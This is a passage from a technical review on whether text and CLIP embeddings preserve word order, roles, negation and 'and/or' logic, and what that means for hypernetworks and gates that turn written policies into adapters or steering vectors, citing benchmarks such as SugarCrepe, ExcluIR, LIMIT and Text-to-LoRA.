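*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that plausibility was a serious problem for these benchmarks. Two text-only models, one rating plausibility and the other grammar, chose captions without the images. At least one of them did better than all 17 versions of CLIP on nine of ten existing benchmark tasks. *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023) found the same weakness. Given two examples to learn from and no images, ChatGPT was right on 90 percent of ARO's relation cases, compared with 81 percent for NegCLIP.

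To correct this, Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write wrong captions that were fluent and sensible, then removed by hand any that were true of the image. They sampled the remaining pairs so that neither text-only model would prefer the right captions overall. Both models now score about 50 percent, which is chance. The table shows the swap results from their retest of CLIP and NegCLIP. All the models are base-size CLIP models, and the older-style captions come from the rules earlier benchmarks used.

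| Model | Older-style swaps, % right | SugarCrepe swaps, % right |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 71.6 | 63.3 |
| Fine-tuned on ordinary COCO captions | 68.8 | 70.8 |
| Fine-tuned on COCO with swapped captions as hard negatives | 94.5 | 76.2 |
| People | 100 | 99.5 |

The hard negatives appear to add 26 points over ordinary fine-tuning on the older-style test, but add five on the corrected test. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from the model learning to recognize odd captions.

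The original diagnosis holds up much better. Odd wrong captions make a test easier, so they can't explain CLIP's low scores. On SugarCrepe, all 17 versions of CLIP scored between 50 and 75 percent on swaps, and size made little difference. OpenAI's base model, with 151 million parameters, got 61.4 percent of object swaps right, and a model with 2.5 billion parameters got 62.2 percent. When the wrong caption instead replaced an object with a new one, the same models scored 90.9 and 96.7 percent.

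SugarCrepe leaves out negation because a "not" would give away which caption is wrong. NegBench avoids this problem by also putting negation in correct captions. Anyone who writes role swaps to test a specification encoder should also avoid giving away the wrong sentence. "The refund approves the manager" is a poor test of whether an encoder tracks who approves what, because the encoder could reject the sentence as implausible without tracking roles.

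Hard-negative training has another drawback. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024) adds hard positives, which are small rewordings that keep a caption's meaning, and reports that models trained on hard negatives can reject these too. NegCLIP's loss shows why, since every slightly altered caption in the batch is wrong and an encoder can lower the loss by moving away from any alteration, whether or not it changes the meaning. A specification encoder trained this way could place "Decline refunds after 30 days" as far from "Refuse refunds after 30 days" as it places a real reversal. The network that computes the control signal would then have more trouble distinguishing a changed policy from a reworded one.

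CLIP encoders are already highly sensitive to rewording without such training. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (Tran and Rossetto, 2025) tested seven CLIP-type models with 190 search queries against about a million video frames. Synonyms and paraphrases changed the top results a great deal. Reducing a query to its keywords or nouns also changed them considerably, while shuffling those words had a smaller effect. This fits the bag-of-words account only loosely, because Tran and Rossetto did not shuffle whole sentences and a list of keywords has few roles to confuse. Paraphrases had the least effect on the model that uses a version of the language model Llama 3 as its text encoder, though it did poorly when queries lost their function words.

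### Is the order missing from the text embedding?

When CLIP matches an image to the wrong caption, the error may come from the text embedding, the image embedding or the comparison between them. The source of the error matters for control systems because a CLIP-based reward depends on all three, while a hypernetwork receives only the text embedding.

Kamath and colleagues tested text embeddings alone by trying to reconstruct captions from them. They adapted the language model T5-large into a decoder and trained it on about three million web captions to write out each caption given only its vector. They then tested it on 18,100 new captions with randomly matched nouns, such as "a crab lifting a rhino", which the decoder could not easily guess from its training. A reconstruction counted as correct only if it matched the caption exactly.

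| Type of caption | CLIP base, % exact | CLIP large | NegCLIP | all-mpnet-base-v2 (text only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "an orange cat" | 38.2 | 81.8 | 42.2 | 91.8 |
| "a cat and a dog" | 13.4 | 48.4 | 52.8 | 56.0 |
| "a cat chasing a dog" | 6.6 | 37.2 | 39.4 | 48.8 |
| "an orange cat and a brown dog" | 17.8 | 23.6 | 35.6 | 32.8 |
| "a cat to the left of a dog" | 6.2 | 17.8 | 36.2 | 44.8 |
| "a cat on the right and a dog on the left" | 1.2 | 0.6 | 12.4 | 3.0 |
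| Average of all types | 13.2 | 28.5 | 28.6 | 41.6 |

The averages leave out captions with negation or numbers, on which the models also did badly. A CLIP model whose text encoder started from the pretrained language model RoBERTa averaged 28.9 percent, about the same as NegCLIP, but did far better than the others on negation. It reconstructed 58 percent of captions like "a cat that is not yawning", compared with 7 percent for the base CLIP. This is probably because RoBERTa was trained on ordinary text, where negation is more common than in captions.

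A single vector is large enough for these captions. The researchers trained another encoder specifically so that a decoder could recover its input, and it reached 92.9 percent with a vector of 1,024 numbers. CLIP's vectors have 512 or 768 numbers, and the text-only encoder's have 768. The difference in length probably matters less than the difference in training, since the text-only encoder did much better than the large CLIP with vectors of the same length.

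Many failures were word-order errors. When each attribute in a caption belonged to a particular object and the decoder produced all the right words, it still arranged them wrongly 52 percent of the time for the base CLIP, 56 percent for the large one and 44 percent for the text-only encoder. The rate for NegCLIP was 37 percent, the lowest of the five encoders, so hard negatives improved the text embedding somewhat.

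These failures also predict errors with images. Kamath and colleagues collected 600 pairs of photographs with captions that differ in one word, such as "before" and "after", and applied Winoground's tests. When the decoder got at least one caption wrong, the large CLIP model failed the image test 96 percent of the time. When it got both right, CLIP still failed 59 percent of the time. They conclude that recoverable text is necessary for good matching but not sufficient. They also found that four CLIP-type models averaged 47 percent on Winoground's text test when captions had at most five words and 18.5 percent when they had more than ten. This is discouraging for written policies, which usually have more than five words.

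Results from Koishigarina and colleagues seem to contradict this. They trained a separate linear probe for each object, and the probes identified the object's color from CLIP's text embedding almost perfectly. The probe for "cube" takes the embedding of a caption such as "blue cylinder and red cube", computes one weighted sum of its coordinates for each of eight colors, and selects the color with the highest sum. With up to ten objects in a caption, the probes still identified all of an object's colors correctly more than 80 percent of the time.

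Their comparison of text and image probes helps explain why CLIP doesn't use this information when it matches captions to images. The weights that identify a cube's color in text embeddings and those that do so in image embeddings had a cosine similarity of only 0.09 to 0.20. Both embeddings encode which object is red, but along nearly unrelated directions. Because CLIP compares text and image embeddings coordinate by coordinate, agreement about which object is red has little effect on the match score.

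The linear fix rotates and stretches the text embedding until the directions agree. It replaces the usual score v·t with

v·(At)

where A is a square matrix. Koishigarina and colleagues started from the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and trained A contrastively with swapped captions as hard negatives while leaving both encoders fixed. On their three synthetic datasets, accuracy rose from between 50 and 58 percent to between 94 and 97 percent. The cosine between the text and image probes rose to between 0.65 and 0.78.

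The fix does less for natural captions. On SugarCrepe's swaps, it raised accuracy from 62 to 74 percent, close to NegCLIP's 75, although A has only 262,000 trainable parameters and NegCLIP trains all 151 million of CLIP's. A matrix trained on ordinary COCO captions reached 69 percent, so more than half of the gain didn't depend on swapped captions. The fix also slightly lowered accuracy in classifying images of single objects.

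The synthetic data also supports the explanation that CLIP learns only the distinctions its batches require. The matrix reached 95 percent accuracy with or without added swaps on a dataset with three shapes and eight colors, where ordinary batches already contain many captions that differ only in which object has which color. Adding the swaps raised accuracy from 90 to 94 percent on a dataset with 12 animals and eight colors, where such captions are rarer.

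The reconstruction and probe results are compatible if the embedding contains the word order but extracting it is hard without the right training. Each probe was trained on the exact question it had to answer and chose among a few colors. The decoder had to produce a whole sentence, and it was trained on ordinary web captions, whose words usually suggest their own order. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that the decoder may prefer "a dog chasing a cat" to the reverse because it is more familiar. Failure to reconstruct a caption is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that the embedding lost the word order.

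Besides the high baseline of 85 percent, the probe results are limited because the captions followed a single template and the probes tested colors and textures rather than who acts on whom. Proofs also show that a CLIP-like space can't represent attributes, spatial relations and negation faithfully all at once.

A hypernetwork trained only on ordinary task descriptions is in much the same position as the decoder. Training it on matched swaps brings its position closer to that of the probes. This is worth trying for binding errors before replacing the encoder.

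### Role and direction swaps in text-only encoders

Text-only encoders have no image to match, so misaligned text and image spaces can't explain their errors. In the reconstruction test, all-mpnet-base-v2 had the best average among the existing encoders, but the decoder correctly reconstructed fewer than half of the captions like "a cat chasing a dog" from its embeddings. The decoder turned the embedding of "a dentist after examining an ape" into "an ape after examining a dentist". The same mistake would turn the policy "the agent reports the user" into "the user reports the agent".

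Jina AI, which develops embedding models, has tested sentences with reversed direction or order. With jina-embeddings-v3, "Flight from Berlin to Amsterdam" and "Flight from Amsterdam to Berlin" had a cosine of 0.9884, or a distance of 0.15. In Frias's test, which used a different encoder, the reversed study-drug instruction was almost twice as far from the original. "Coffee tastes better than tea" and its reversal had a cosine of 0.946 with the older jina-embeddings-v2 and 0.972 with bge-base-en-v1.5.

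Jina AI first suspected that mean pooling caused the insensitivity to word order, but bge-base-en-v1.5, which takes its embedding from a special first token instead, was no more sensitive. A sentence about Berlin and a scrambled version of it had a cosine similarity of 0.93 in both bge-base-en-v1.5 and jina-embeddings-v3. Among three BGE encoders with 33 to 335 million parameters, the larger ones separated scrambled sentences from the originals only slightly better. Jina AI suggests that language models learn sentence structure in their first stage of training and lose some of it in the contrastive stage, which agrees with the explanation for CLIP.

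In 180 made-up sentences, scrambling moved the embeddings of longer sentences further. With bge-base-en-v1.5, the average cosine between a sentence and its scrambled version fell from 0.93 at three tokens to 0.88 at 30. The company's explanation is that words in a long sentence can move further from their original neighbors, which changes their token vectors more. A role swap exchanges only two words and leaves the rest of the sentence in order, so in a long policy it may well move the embedding less than these averages suggest.

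These measurements are a vendor's illustrations and shouldn't be used as error rates. The direction and comparison results come from a few chosen sentences, and one pair changes "flew" to "drove" as well as reversing Paris and Tokyo. The pairs include no paraphrases to show how close an encoder places two wordings of the same flight, so it is hard to say whether 0.9884 is too high.

The company then fine-tuned jina-embeddings-v2 and bge-base-en-v1.5 for about five minutes on roughly 11,000 examples of negation and word order. The cosine for the coffee and tea pair fell from 0.946 to 0.876 with the Jina model and from 0.972 to 0.903 with BGE. The cosine for "standing by the table" and "standing far from the table" fell much further, from 0.912 to 0.448 with the Jina model. About 10,000 of the examples concerned negation, so the encoders were trained on far more pairs of that kind. These falls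 are encouraging, but the hard-positive objection applies here too, because lower cosines for reversals are useful only if the cosines for paraphrases stay high.

The best recent evidence on text-only encoders is more favorable. Wu and Zhang's 2026 test swapped the included and excluded features by putting the same words in a different order. Six single-vector encoders scored well on blunt wording, so they must have used word order to tell which feature to exclude. Some current encoders can evidently apply a short command to the right feature.

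Few studies have directly tested recent text-only encoders on role swaps, so it is less clear whether they can also keep track of who acts on whom. "The agent reports the user" is probably a hard case, because agents and users can each plausibly report the other. In a sentence about a horse eating grass, a network can guess the roles from what usually happens.

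## Conjunctions, exceptions and the limits of a single vector

Many written policies join conditions with words such as "and", "or" and "unless". An encoder can represent each condition and still lose how they combine. The table compares four refund policies for items that customers return late, opened, or both.

| Refuse a refund if the item is | Late only | Opened only | Late and opened |
|---|---|---|---|
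| late and opened | pay | pay | refuse |
| late or opened | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| late but not opened | refuse | pay | pay |
| late, unless it is opened | refuse | pay | pay |

The last two policies are equivalent, but every other pair disagrees in two of the three cases. All four mention the same two conditions, so an encoder that recorded only which conditions appear would give them the same embedding. "And" can also join duties. Under "Refuse late refunds and log every request", the model has to log even requests unrelated to late refunds.

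Long policies add another difficulty because the encoder usually computes a policy's vector before the customer's message arrives. The message may concern only one rule in ten, but the vector has to represent all ten.

### What adding vectors does to a combined rule

Suppose an encoder gives "refuse late refunds" the vector a and "log every request" the vector b, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. Averaging them and scaling the result to length 1 gives the combined rule the vector

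m = (a + b)/√2

A gate compares this rule with reports of what an agent did, and should approve only reports of both actions. A report that mentions only the refusal has the vector a, and its cosine with m is 1/√2, or 0.71. Another report mentions the refusal, the logging and three unrelated things, such as a greeting, an apology and a voucher. If these three have vectors c, d and e, perpendicular to a, b and each other, the report's vector is (a + b + c + d + e)/√5 and its cosine with m is 2/√10, or 0.63. The incomplete report scores higher than the complete one, so the gate cannot use any threshold to approve the complete report and block the incomplete one.

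Exclusion fails more simply. If the encoder also uses a + b for "A but not B", a text about both scores 1 and a text about A alone scores 0.71, when the text about A alone should score higher. Subtracting gives (a − b)/√2, which scores 0.71 for A alone and 0 for both. The word "not" therefore has to change the sign of part of the vector. A transformer could learn this, but search tests suggest that most encoders do it poorly.

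### Search queries with "and", "or" and "not"

In *QUEST*, Malaviya, Shaw and colleagues (2023) combined Wikipedia categories into 3,357 search queries, such as "Indian sport films that are not about cricket". Each query has up to 20 right answers among about 325,000 articles. In their best system, an encoder built from the language model T5-Large picked 100 candidates, then a second T5 model read each candidate together with the query and accepted or rejected it.

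The system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.27 for single categories and 0.28 for "A or B", but 0.19 for "A but not B" and 0.09 for "A and B". These comparisons are rough because the categories and the number of right answers also differ between query types.

When the encoder ranked a wrong article above a right one for an "A and B" query, the wrong article met one of the two conditions in 63.5 percent of cases, as if the query had said "or". For "A but not B", 59 percent of the wrong articles belonged to the excluded category. The second T5 model made similar mistakes even though it read the query and the article together, so compressing the query into one vector can't be the only cause. Of the articles it wrongly accepted for "A and B", 83 percent met one condition.

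Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ExcluIR*, tested exclusion by itself with 3,452 hand-checked queries. One asks for a film starring Paul Walker other than the Christmas drama "Noel". A model is right if it ranks the wanted article above the unwanted one, in this case Walker's biography above the article about "Noel". Guessing would be right half the time. The researchers trained models on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, then repeated the training with about 70,000 exclusion queries added.

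| Model | How it matches a query to a document | Right, % | Right after exclusion training, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | One vector per text | 58.8 | 61.0 |
| Sentence-T5 | One vector per text | 67.8 | 68.0 |
| GTR | One vector per text | 68.3 | 70.0 |
| ColBERT | One vector per token | 60.0 | 59.7 |
| GENRE | Reads the query and writes a title | 58.7 | 70.5 |
| NCI | Reads the query and writes a document code | 56.8 | 73.0 |
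| SEAL | Reads the query and writes phrases from the document | 60.0 | 78.0 |

The single-vector models gained little. Sentence-T5 improved from 55 to 67 percent when the researchers started from a different training set with fewer exclusions, so exclusion training helps somewhat, but no single-vector model got above 70 percent.

ColBERT's result is surprising, because it keeps a vector for every token and so loses less of the query. The weakness is in how it computes the score:

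score = Σᵢ maxⱼ qᵢ·dⱼ

For each query token, ColBERT finds the most similar document token, then adds up their similarity scores. If the other token vectors stay the same, extra text in a document can raise a token's maximum score but never lower it, so a mention of "Noel" can't count against an article. In individual queries, Zhang and colleagues found that the token "excluding" matched nothing in the unwanted document, while the name of the excluded band matched strongly. The formula suits "and" much better because a document that lacks one condition also lacks the matches for its words.

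The three models that write out an answer also start from a vector per token, but they combine these vectors with trained attention layers instead of a fixed sum. They gained far more from the same exclusion queries. Other differences between the models may contribute to the larger gain, but the result is encouraging for a hypernetwork, which could combine token vectors in much the same way.

### One rule among many

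If an encoder simply adds rule vectors, reversing one rule changes the embedding less as the policy gets longer. Suppose a policy's embedding is the sum of ten perpendicular rule vectors, scaled to length 1. Each rule then has a cosine of only 1/√10, or 0.32, with the whole policy. If a rule and its reversal have a cosine of 0.95, the distance between their vectors is 0.32. Reversing that rule in the ten-rule policy leaves a cosine of (9 + 0.95)/10 = 0.995 between the old and new embeddings, which is a distance of 0.10. The network that computes the control signal therefore has to respond to a difference about a third as large.

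*MultiConIR* (2025) measured how often models ranked the right document above a similar wrong one as the query grew from one condition to ten. For encoders, the rate fell by 14 points on average. Rerankers, which read the query and document together, did better with one condition, but their rates fell much more. The BGE reranker from the NevIR tests fell from 87 to 45 percent, and another BGE model fell from 91 to 56 percent. Reading the query and document together evidently doesn't guarantee that a model applies every condition.

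CLIP's image embeddings show a similar dilution. *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared photographs with the names of the objects in them. The more objects a photograph contained, the lower its average cosine similarity to those names. Beyond six to eight objects, the photographs were about as close to the names as images of random noise were.

### How many combinations fit in a vector

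A vector with more numbers can represent more combinations. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a limit on how many. Take n documents, and require that for every group of k documents some query ranks exactly that group at the top. Require also that the lowest score in the group is at least 2γ above the highest score outside it. If all vectors have length 1 and d dimensions, the number of groups C(n, k) must satisfy

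C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

The proof starts with two different groups, S and T, whose queries have the vectors s and t. Some document v is in S but not T, and some document w is in T but not S. Query s scores v at least 2γ above w, and query t does the reverse. Adding the two inequalities gives

(s − t)·(v − w) ≥ 4γ

Since v and w have length 1, |v − w| is at most 2, so |s − t| is at least 2γ. The query vectors for different groups must therefore be at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of points that far apart can fit on a sphere in d dimensions.

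With a million documents and γ = 0.1, the formula gives a minimum of 12 dimensions for all pairs, 425 for all groups of 100 and 3,296 for all groups of 1,000. Large search engines can plausibly reach this limit.

Specifications probably won't reach this limit. A policy with n independent rules, each on or off, has 2ⁿ versions. If their embeddings must be at least 0.2 apart, the same counting argument gives 2ⁿ ≤ 11^d. For an embedding of 768 numbers (d = 768), this excludes only policies with more than about 2,600 rules, and encoders fail with far fewer rules than that.

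Weller and colleagues showed this with LIMIT, a test of 50,000 short profiles of invented people. Each profile lists fewer than 50 things the person likes, and each of the 1,000 queries, such as "Who likes apples?", has two right answers. Single-vector encoders struggled to rank even 20 percent of the right profiles in their top 100 results.

The failure isn't due to a lack of dimensions. All the right answers come from 46 profiles, and when the researchers optimized the vectors directly, without any text, 12 dimensions were enough to return every pair of them. Encoders with 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions still could not solve a version with only those 46 profiles, and the best put fewer than 60 percent of the right ones in its top two. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all the profiles and queries in one prompt, answered every query correctly. Unfamiliar material is also a poor explanation, because fine-tuning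 an encoder on similar profiles raised the share of right answers it placed in its top ten from near zero to only 2.8 percent.

A LIMIT profile resembles a long policy in that it lists unrelated items, only one of which matters to a given query. The LIMIT results therefore suggest that putting a long rulebook into one vector is risky, at least for systems that compare vectors by cosine.

*Reproducing Complex Set-Compositional Information Retrieval* (Degenhart, Timman and colleagues, 2026) extended the test with queries such as "Who likes Thin Mints but not the Los Angeles Rams?" The table shows the share of the correct profiles that each model ranked in its top 100.

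| Model | How it represents a text | Queries for one item, % | Queries with "and", "or" or "but not", % |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Word counts | 96.4 | 83.7 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | One vector per token | 93.0 | 73.3 |
| SPLADE | A learned weight for each vocabulary word | 81.0 | 61.4 |
| Contriever | One vector | 14.6 | 11.2 |
| GritLM-7B | One vector | 9.7 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | One vector | 5.1 | 4.5 |

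The single-vector encoders already fail when the query names one item, so their scores on combined queries are weak evidence of how they handle "and" or "not". The other models score 13 to 20 points lower on combined queries than on single-item ones. GTE-ModernColBERT's single-item score is uncertain, because Weller and colleagues got 55 percent for the same model, but either score is far above those of the single-vector encoders.

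Word matching isn't a general solution, because it does poorly when queries and documents use different words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the 46 profiles with synonyms, BM25's score fell by 89 percent and Qwen3's by 39 percent. On QUEST, where queries and articles often use different words, Degenhart and colleagues found that GritLM returned 42 percent of the right articles in its top 100 and BM25 returned 20 percent. But GritLM's ranking score fell from about 0.35 for queries with one condition to about 0.13 for queries with three.

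They also tested a method that adds and subtracts SPLADE vectors to match the logic of the query. For "A but not B", subtraction raised the ranking score from 0.17 to 0.37 on the extended LIMIT test and from 0.10 to 0.19 on QUEST. For "A and B", the method scored only 0.09 on the extended test, and it scored 0.01 with three conditions. These results are what we would expect from the example of the two reports, because subtraction ranks texts about A alone first, while addition doesn't require a text to meet both conditions.

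Large language models did well at judging a short list. In a pool with all the right profiles and ten wrong ones, gpt-oss-120b got a ranking score of 0.97 out of 1. MonoT5, a small reranker, scored 0.03. A random order would score at least 0.27 on these pools, so MonoT5 must have systematically ranked wrong profiles above right ones. The researchers conclude that it lacks the capacity for such queries, but a fault in the setup could also explain the low score.

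### Two impossibility arguments

Two papers argue that no amount of training can make a CLIP-like space, which matches images and descriptions by cosine, handle logic correctly.

*On the Potential of CLIP for Compositional Logical Reasoning* (Brody, 2023) starts from a strict standard. A true description, including one that contains "and" or "or", must have a cosine of exactly 1 with its image, and a false description must have a cosine of exactly −1. Brody also assumes that every description is true of some images and false of others, and that every image has both true and false descriptions.

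Suppose photo i shows only a cat and photo j shows only a dog.

1. "A cat or a dog" is true of both photos, so its vector points in the same direction as i and in the same direction as j. The two photos therefore share one direction.
2. "A dog" is true of j, so its vector points in that direction too.
3. "A dog" is false of i, so its vector must also point in the opposite direction.

No vector can do both, so no CLIP-like model meets the standard. The contradiction follows from the requirements for basic descriptions, "or" and negation alone, so adding a requirement for "and" can't remove it.

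Brody leaves open what happens if the cosines only have to be close to 1 and −1, but adding up angles gives part of the answer. Suppose a true description must be within an angle θ of its image, and a false one within θ of the opposite direction. Then i is within θ of "a cat or a dog", which is within θ of j, which is within θ of "a dog", so the angle between i and "a dog" is at most 3θ. But "a dog" is false of i, so that angle must be at least 180° − θ, which is impossible if θ is less than 45°. The contradiction therefore holds whenever true descriptions need a cosine above 0.71 and false ones need a cosine below −0.71.

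The obstacle disappears if true descriptions only have to score higher than false ones. Suppose each of N photos has its own coordinate, and each description has the value 1/√N in the coordinates of the photos it fits and −1/√N in the rest. Then every true description scores 1/√N and every false one −1/√N, whatever combination of "and", "or" and "not" it contains. This isn't a practical design, because it takes one dimension per photo and the margin shrinks as N grows. But it shows that the obstacle comes from Brody's requirement that cosines be high, not from logic itself.

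Kang and colleagues start from weaker conditions, most of them simple inequalities:

- Basic description: an image is closer to the names of its own objects than to other names, and images of the same object are closer to each other than to images of a different object.
- Binding: an image of a red car and a black ball has a different embedding from an image of a black car and a red ball.
- Spatial relations: moving an object changes the embedding, and images that share a position or relation are closer than images that don't.
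- Negation: "x" and "not x" are further apart than other pairs, an image of x matches "not x" worse than it matches other texts, and "not x" and "not y" are closer to each other than "x" and "y" are.

They conclude that a space meeting the condition for basic description can't meet any of the other three. For the binding argument, let x and y be the vectors for the car and the ball, and r and k the vectors for "red" and "black".

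1. An image of two objects should be close to both and far from everything else. The vector that does this best points along x + y.
2. Changing an object's color should move its embedding slightly, towards the color's vector. A red car is therefore (1 − δ)x + pr, where δ is small and p sets the strength of the color. A black ball is (1 − δ)y + qk.
3. If neither color is more typical of one object than of the other, p and q stay the same when the colors trade places. The image of the red car and black ball is then, apart from its length,

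(1 − δ)(x + y) + pr + qk

and the image of the black car and red ball is exactly the same.

The proof is weakest at its first step, where it uses the single vector that best satisfies the condition. The condition requires only that the image is closer to its own objects than to others. If we add a short vector w, perpendicular to all the others, to the first image's embedding and subtract it from the second's, the two images have different embeddings, and every inequality still holds as long as w is short enough. The argument explains why an encoder that only adds up concepts loses binding, but it doesn't prove that every CLIP-like encoder must.

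The negation argument has the same gap, because it relies on choosing optimal vectors. Kang and colleagues derive that the best vector for "not x" is −x. "Not a chair" and "not a penguin" are then exactly as similar as "a chair" and "a penguin", although far more images fit both negations than fit both originals. But suppose all negated texts share a direction n, so that "not x" is (n − x)/√2, where x, y and n are perpendicular unit vectors. The cosine between "not x" and "not y" is then 0.5, compared with 0 between x and y, and the cosine between x and "not x" is −0.71. These vectors meet all three parts of the negation condition. Real encoders may already do something similar, since *Similarity Is Not Logic* found that "not" shifts different concepts in a broadly similar direction. The spatial argument also relies on choosing optimal vectors.

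### Scoring every token against every patch

Kang and colleagues propose replacing CLIP's single cosine with a table of cosines. CLIP computes a vector for each text token and each small image patch before it produces its final embeddings. Their method calculates the cosine between every token and every patch, giving a 30-by-197 table. It then replaces the rows for words such as "above" and "not", which match no particular patch, with fixed random values that serve as labels. A small network with two convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, turns the table into a score.

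| Test | Chance, % | CLIP with ordinary cosine, % right | CLIP with the table of cosines, % right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colors of two objects (NCD) | 50 | 63.1 | 95.7 |
| Spatial relations (WhatsUp) | 25 | 30.5 | 63.7 |
| Negation (NegBench, COCO) | 25 | 41.5 | 48.6 |

In a version trained on synthetic images, removing the labels for function words lowered the WhatsUp score from 62.6 to 48.6 percent. The gains are much smaller on natural captions. On SugarCrepe's object swaps, accuracy rose only from 60.2 to 63.8 percent, even with a language model simplifying the captions and identifying new function words.

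### Comparing a vector and reading it

Both impossibility arguments concern matching by cosine similarity, so they are relevant to gates and to CLIP-based rewards. A hypernetwork instead applies a trained function to the embedding, so it can respond to a small component for "and" or "or" even if that component barely affects the cosine similarity.

If the binding proof held exactly, even a hypernetwork could not recover binding, because no function can separate identical embeddings. But linear probes recovered binding from CLIP's text vector almost perfectly, so in practice the embeddings differ. Kang and colleagues also argue that no re-projection of CLIP's embeddings can repair the space, but Koishigarina and colleagues largely repaired binding on their synthetic images by training a single matrix.

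Spatial relations are a harder case. Kang and colleagues trained a small network to score pairs of finished text and image embeddings, and it got 25 percent right on WhatsUp, the same as guessing. Either the embeddings had lost the relations or the training was too limited to find them. The result doesn't show whether the problem was in the text embedding or the image embedding, but it does show that a trained network can't be relied on to extract whatever cosine similarity misses.

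Passing the hypernetwork a vector for every token avoids the merging step. Many encoders already compute these vectors before pooling, so the hypernetwork can use them without a new encoder, but its input then grows with the length of the policy. It still has to learn how the parts combine. ColBERT kept a vector for every token and did poorly on exclusions, so the hypernetwork probably needs training examples in which only "and", "or" or "unless" changes, whether it receives one vector or many.

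## Generating adapters and steering vectors from an encoded description

A hypernetwork learns to respond to "not" or "unless" only if its training rewards doing so. Developers have mostly trained and tested these weight generators on standard benchmarks, such as science questions or math problems, with some text about each task as the specification. The systems often score well, but that doesn't show that the wording of the specification had much effect, and in some cases it clearly had very little.

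### Text-to-LoRA step by step

Text-to-LoRA produces an adapter for Mistral-7B-Instruct in four steps:

1. Someone describes a task. One description used in training begins "This task challenges your problem-solving abilities through mathematical reasoning."
2. The embedding model gte-large-en-v1.5, whose weights stay fixed, turns the description into a single vector z.
3. Software joins z to two learned vectors. One, eₗ, identifies a layer of Mistral, and the other, eₘ, identifies a module, which is a type of weight matrix within that layer.
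4. The hypernetwork h turns the joined vector into the two thin matrices of a LoRA adapter, (A, B) = h(z, eₘ, eₗ).

*LatentSkill* (2026) uses one hypernetwork, a plain stack of fully connected layers, for all of Mistral's layers and modules. The software processes every combination of layer and module in one batch.

Charakorn and colleagues trained the hypernetwork on 479 tasks, each with a description and 128 worked examples. They had the adapted Mistral answer the examples and used its errors to adjust the hypernetwork, keeping Mistral itself fixed. They also tried training the hypernetwork to copy existing adapters, but it then generalized less well to new tasks.

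*LoRA Adapters On Tap* gives the average results on ten reasoning benchmarks:

| Mistral-7B-Instruct with | Average accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| A plain prompt | 55.8 |
| The task description in the prompt | 60.6 |
| One adapter trained on all 479 tasks | 66.3 |
| An adapter from Text-to-LoRA | 67.7 |

Most of the improvement doesn't seem to depend on the description. The 479-task adapter, which is the same for every benchmark, provides 10.5 of the 11.9 points that Text-to-LoRA gains over the plain prompt. That leaves about 1.4 points for the description, though a single adapter is only a rough guide to what the hypernetwork would produce from a constant input. Putting the description in the prompt, where Mistral can process every word, gains 4.8 points, less than half the gain from the adapter that doesn't use it.

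Charakorn and colleagues tested the effect of the description more directly. They generated adapters from descriptions that fit the benchmark (aligned) and from ones that didn't (unaligned). The adapters from unaligned descriptions scored lower. In an example from The Decoder's *new method adapts language models without training*, Mistral got a word problem about counting sheep wrong alone and with an adapter from a generic description, but right with adapters from descriptions that fit the task.

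This is good evidence that a description's topic affects the adapter, but weak evidence that finer details do, because an unaligned description can differ from the right one in its subject and nearly all its words. Even the topic may matter only moderately. SourcePulse's *text-to-lora by SakanaAI*, a summary of the project's code page, notes that the hypernetwork can produce reasonable adapters from random descriptions.

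Text-to-LoRA also did about as well with embeddings from a Mistral language model as with those from gte-large-en-v1.5. This suggests that the system is robust, but also that the benchmarks are undemanding. Encoders differ widely in how well they handle negation, so a test that depended on it would probably have shown a difference between these two.

### Recognizing a dataset

The specification can also be a batch of unlabeled questions instead of an instruction, as in *Drag-and-Drop LLMs* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2025). Sentence-BERT encodes the questions, 128 at a time for common-sense reasoning, and a convolutional network turns the resulting vectors into a LoRA adapter. To train this network, the researchers fine-tuned adapters on several datasets and saved them. They then paired the adapters with random batches of questions from the dataset each was fine-tuned on, and trained the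 network to reproduce the saved weights.

In one experiment, the researchers trained the network on six common-sense datasets and tested it on a seventh, ARC-c, which consists of difficult school science questions. The small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B got 38.3 percent right without an adapter. The table shows its accuracy with the adapters generated using each encoder.

| Encoder | Accuracy on ARC-c, % |
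|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 51.6 |
| GloVe | 50.8 |
| T5-base | 50.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Failed |

GloVe is a set of fixed word vectors from 2014, so "give" has the same vector in "Give refunds" and "Do not give refunds". Replacing a sentence encoder with GloVe lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, or about nine of the 1,172 questions in the ARC-c test set, well within chance variation. The convolutional network receives the word vectors in order and could in principle learn the grammar, but training on six datasets of questions does little to teach it that.

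Qwen2.5-7B failed despite being by far the largest encoder, so its better language understanding didn't help. Liang and colleagues suggest that its size limited how many questions they could pair with adapters at each training step, or that a model built to generate answers produces less varied vectors.

Adding the correct answers to the questions lowered accuracy from 51.6 to 27.0 percent. If the network used the meaning of the text, the answers should have been the most useful part. Liang and colleagues attribute the drop to the answers being only letters from A to D, which makes the datasets look more alike. They describe questions as "fingerprints" of a dataset, and the network apparently uses them to identify the dataset.

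The task may not even require recognizing the dataset. The researchers trained an adapter on ARC-c itself for about 75 steps, and it scored 40.7 percent, well below the generated one. Some of the generated adapter's advantage may therefore come from a general improvement at answering multiple-choice questions. Either way, the score doesn't show whether the system could follow an instruction, because the experiment contains no instructions.

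### When the wrong document works as well

The most direct test of whether the text matters is to replace it with the wrong text. *SKILL2STEER* (Li and Chen, 2026) does this with skill documents, short texts that tell an AI agent how to search, when to stop and how to answer. The system adds a computed shift to the activations of a frozen language model, Qwen3-8B, so it is closer to a steering vector than to a weight change.

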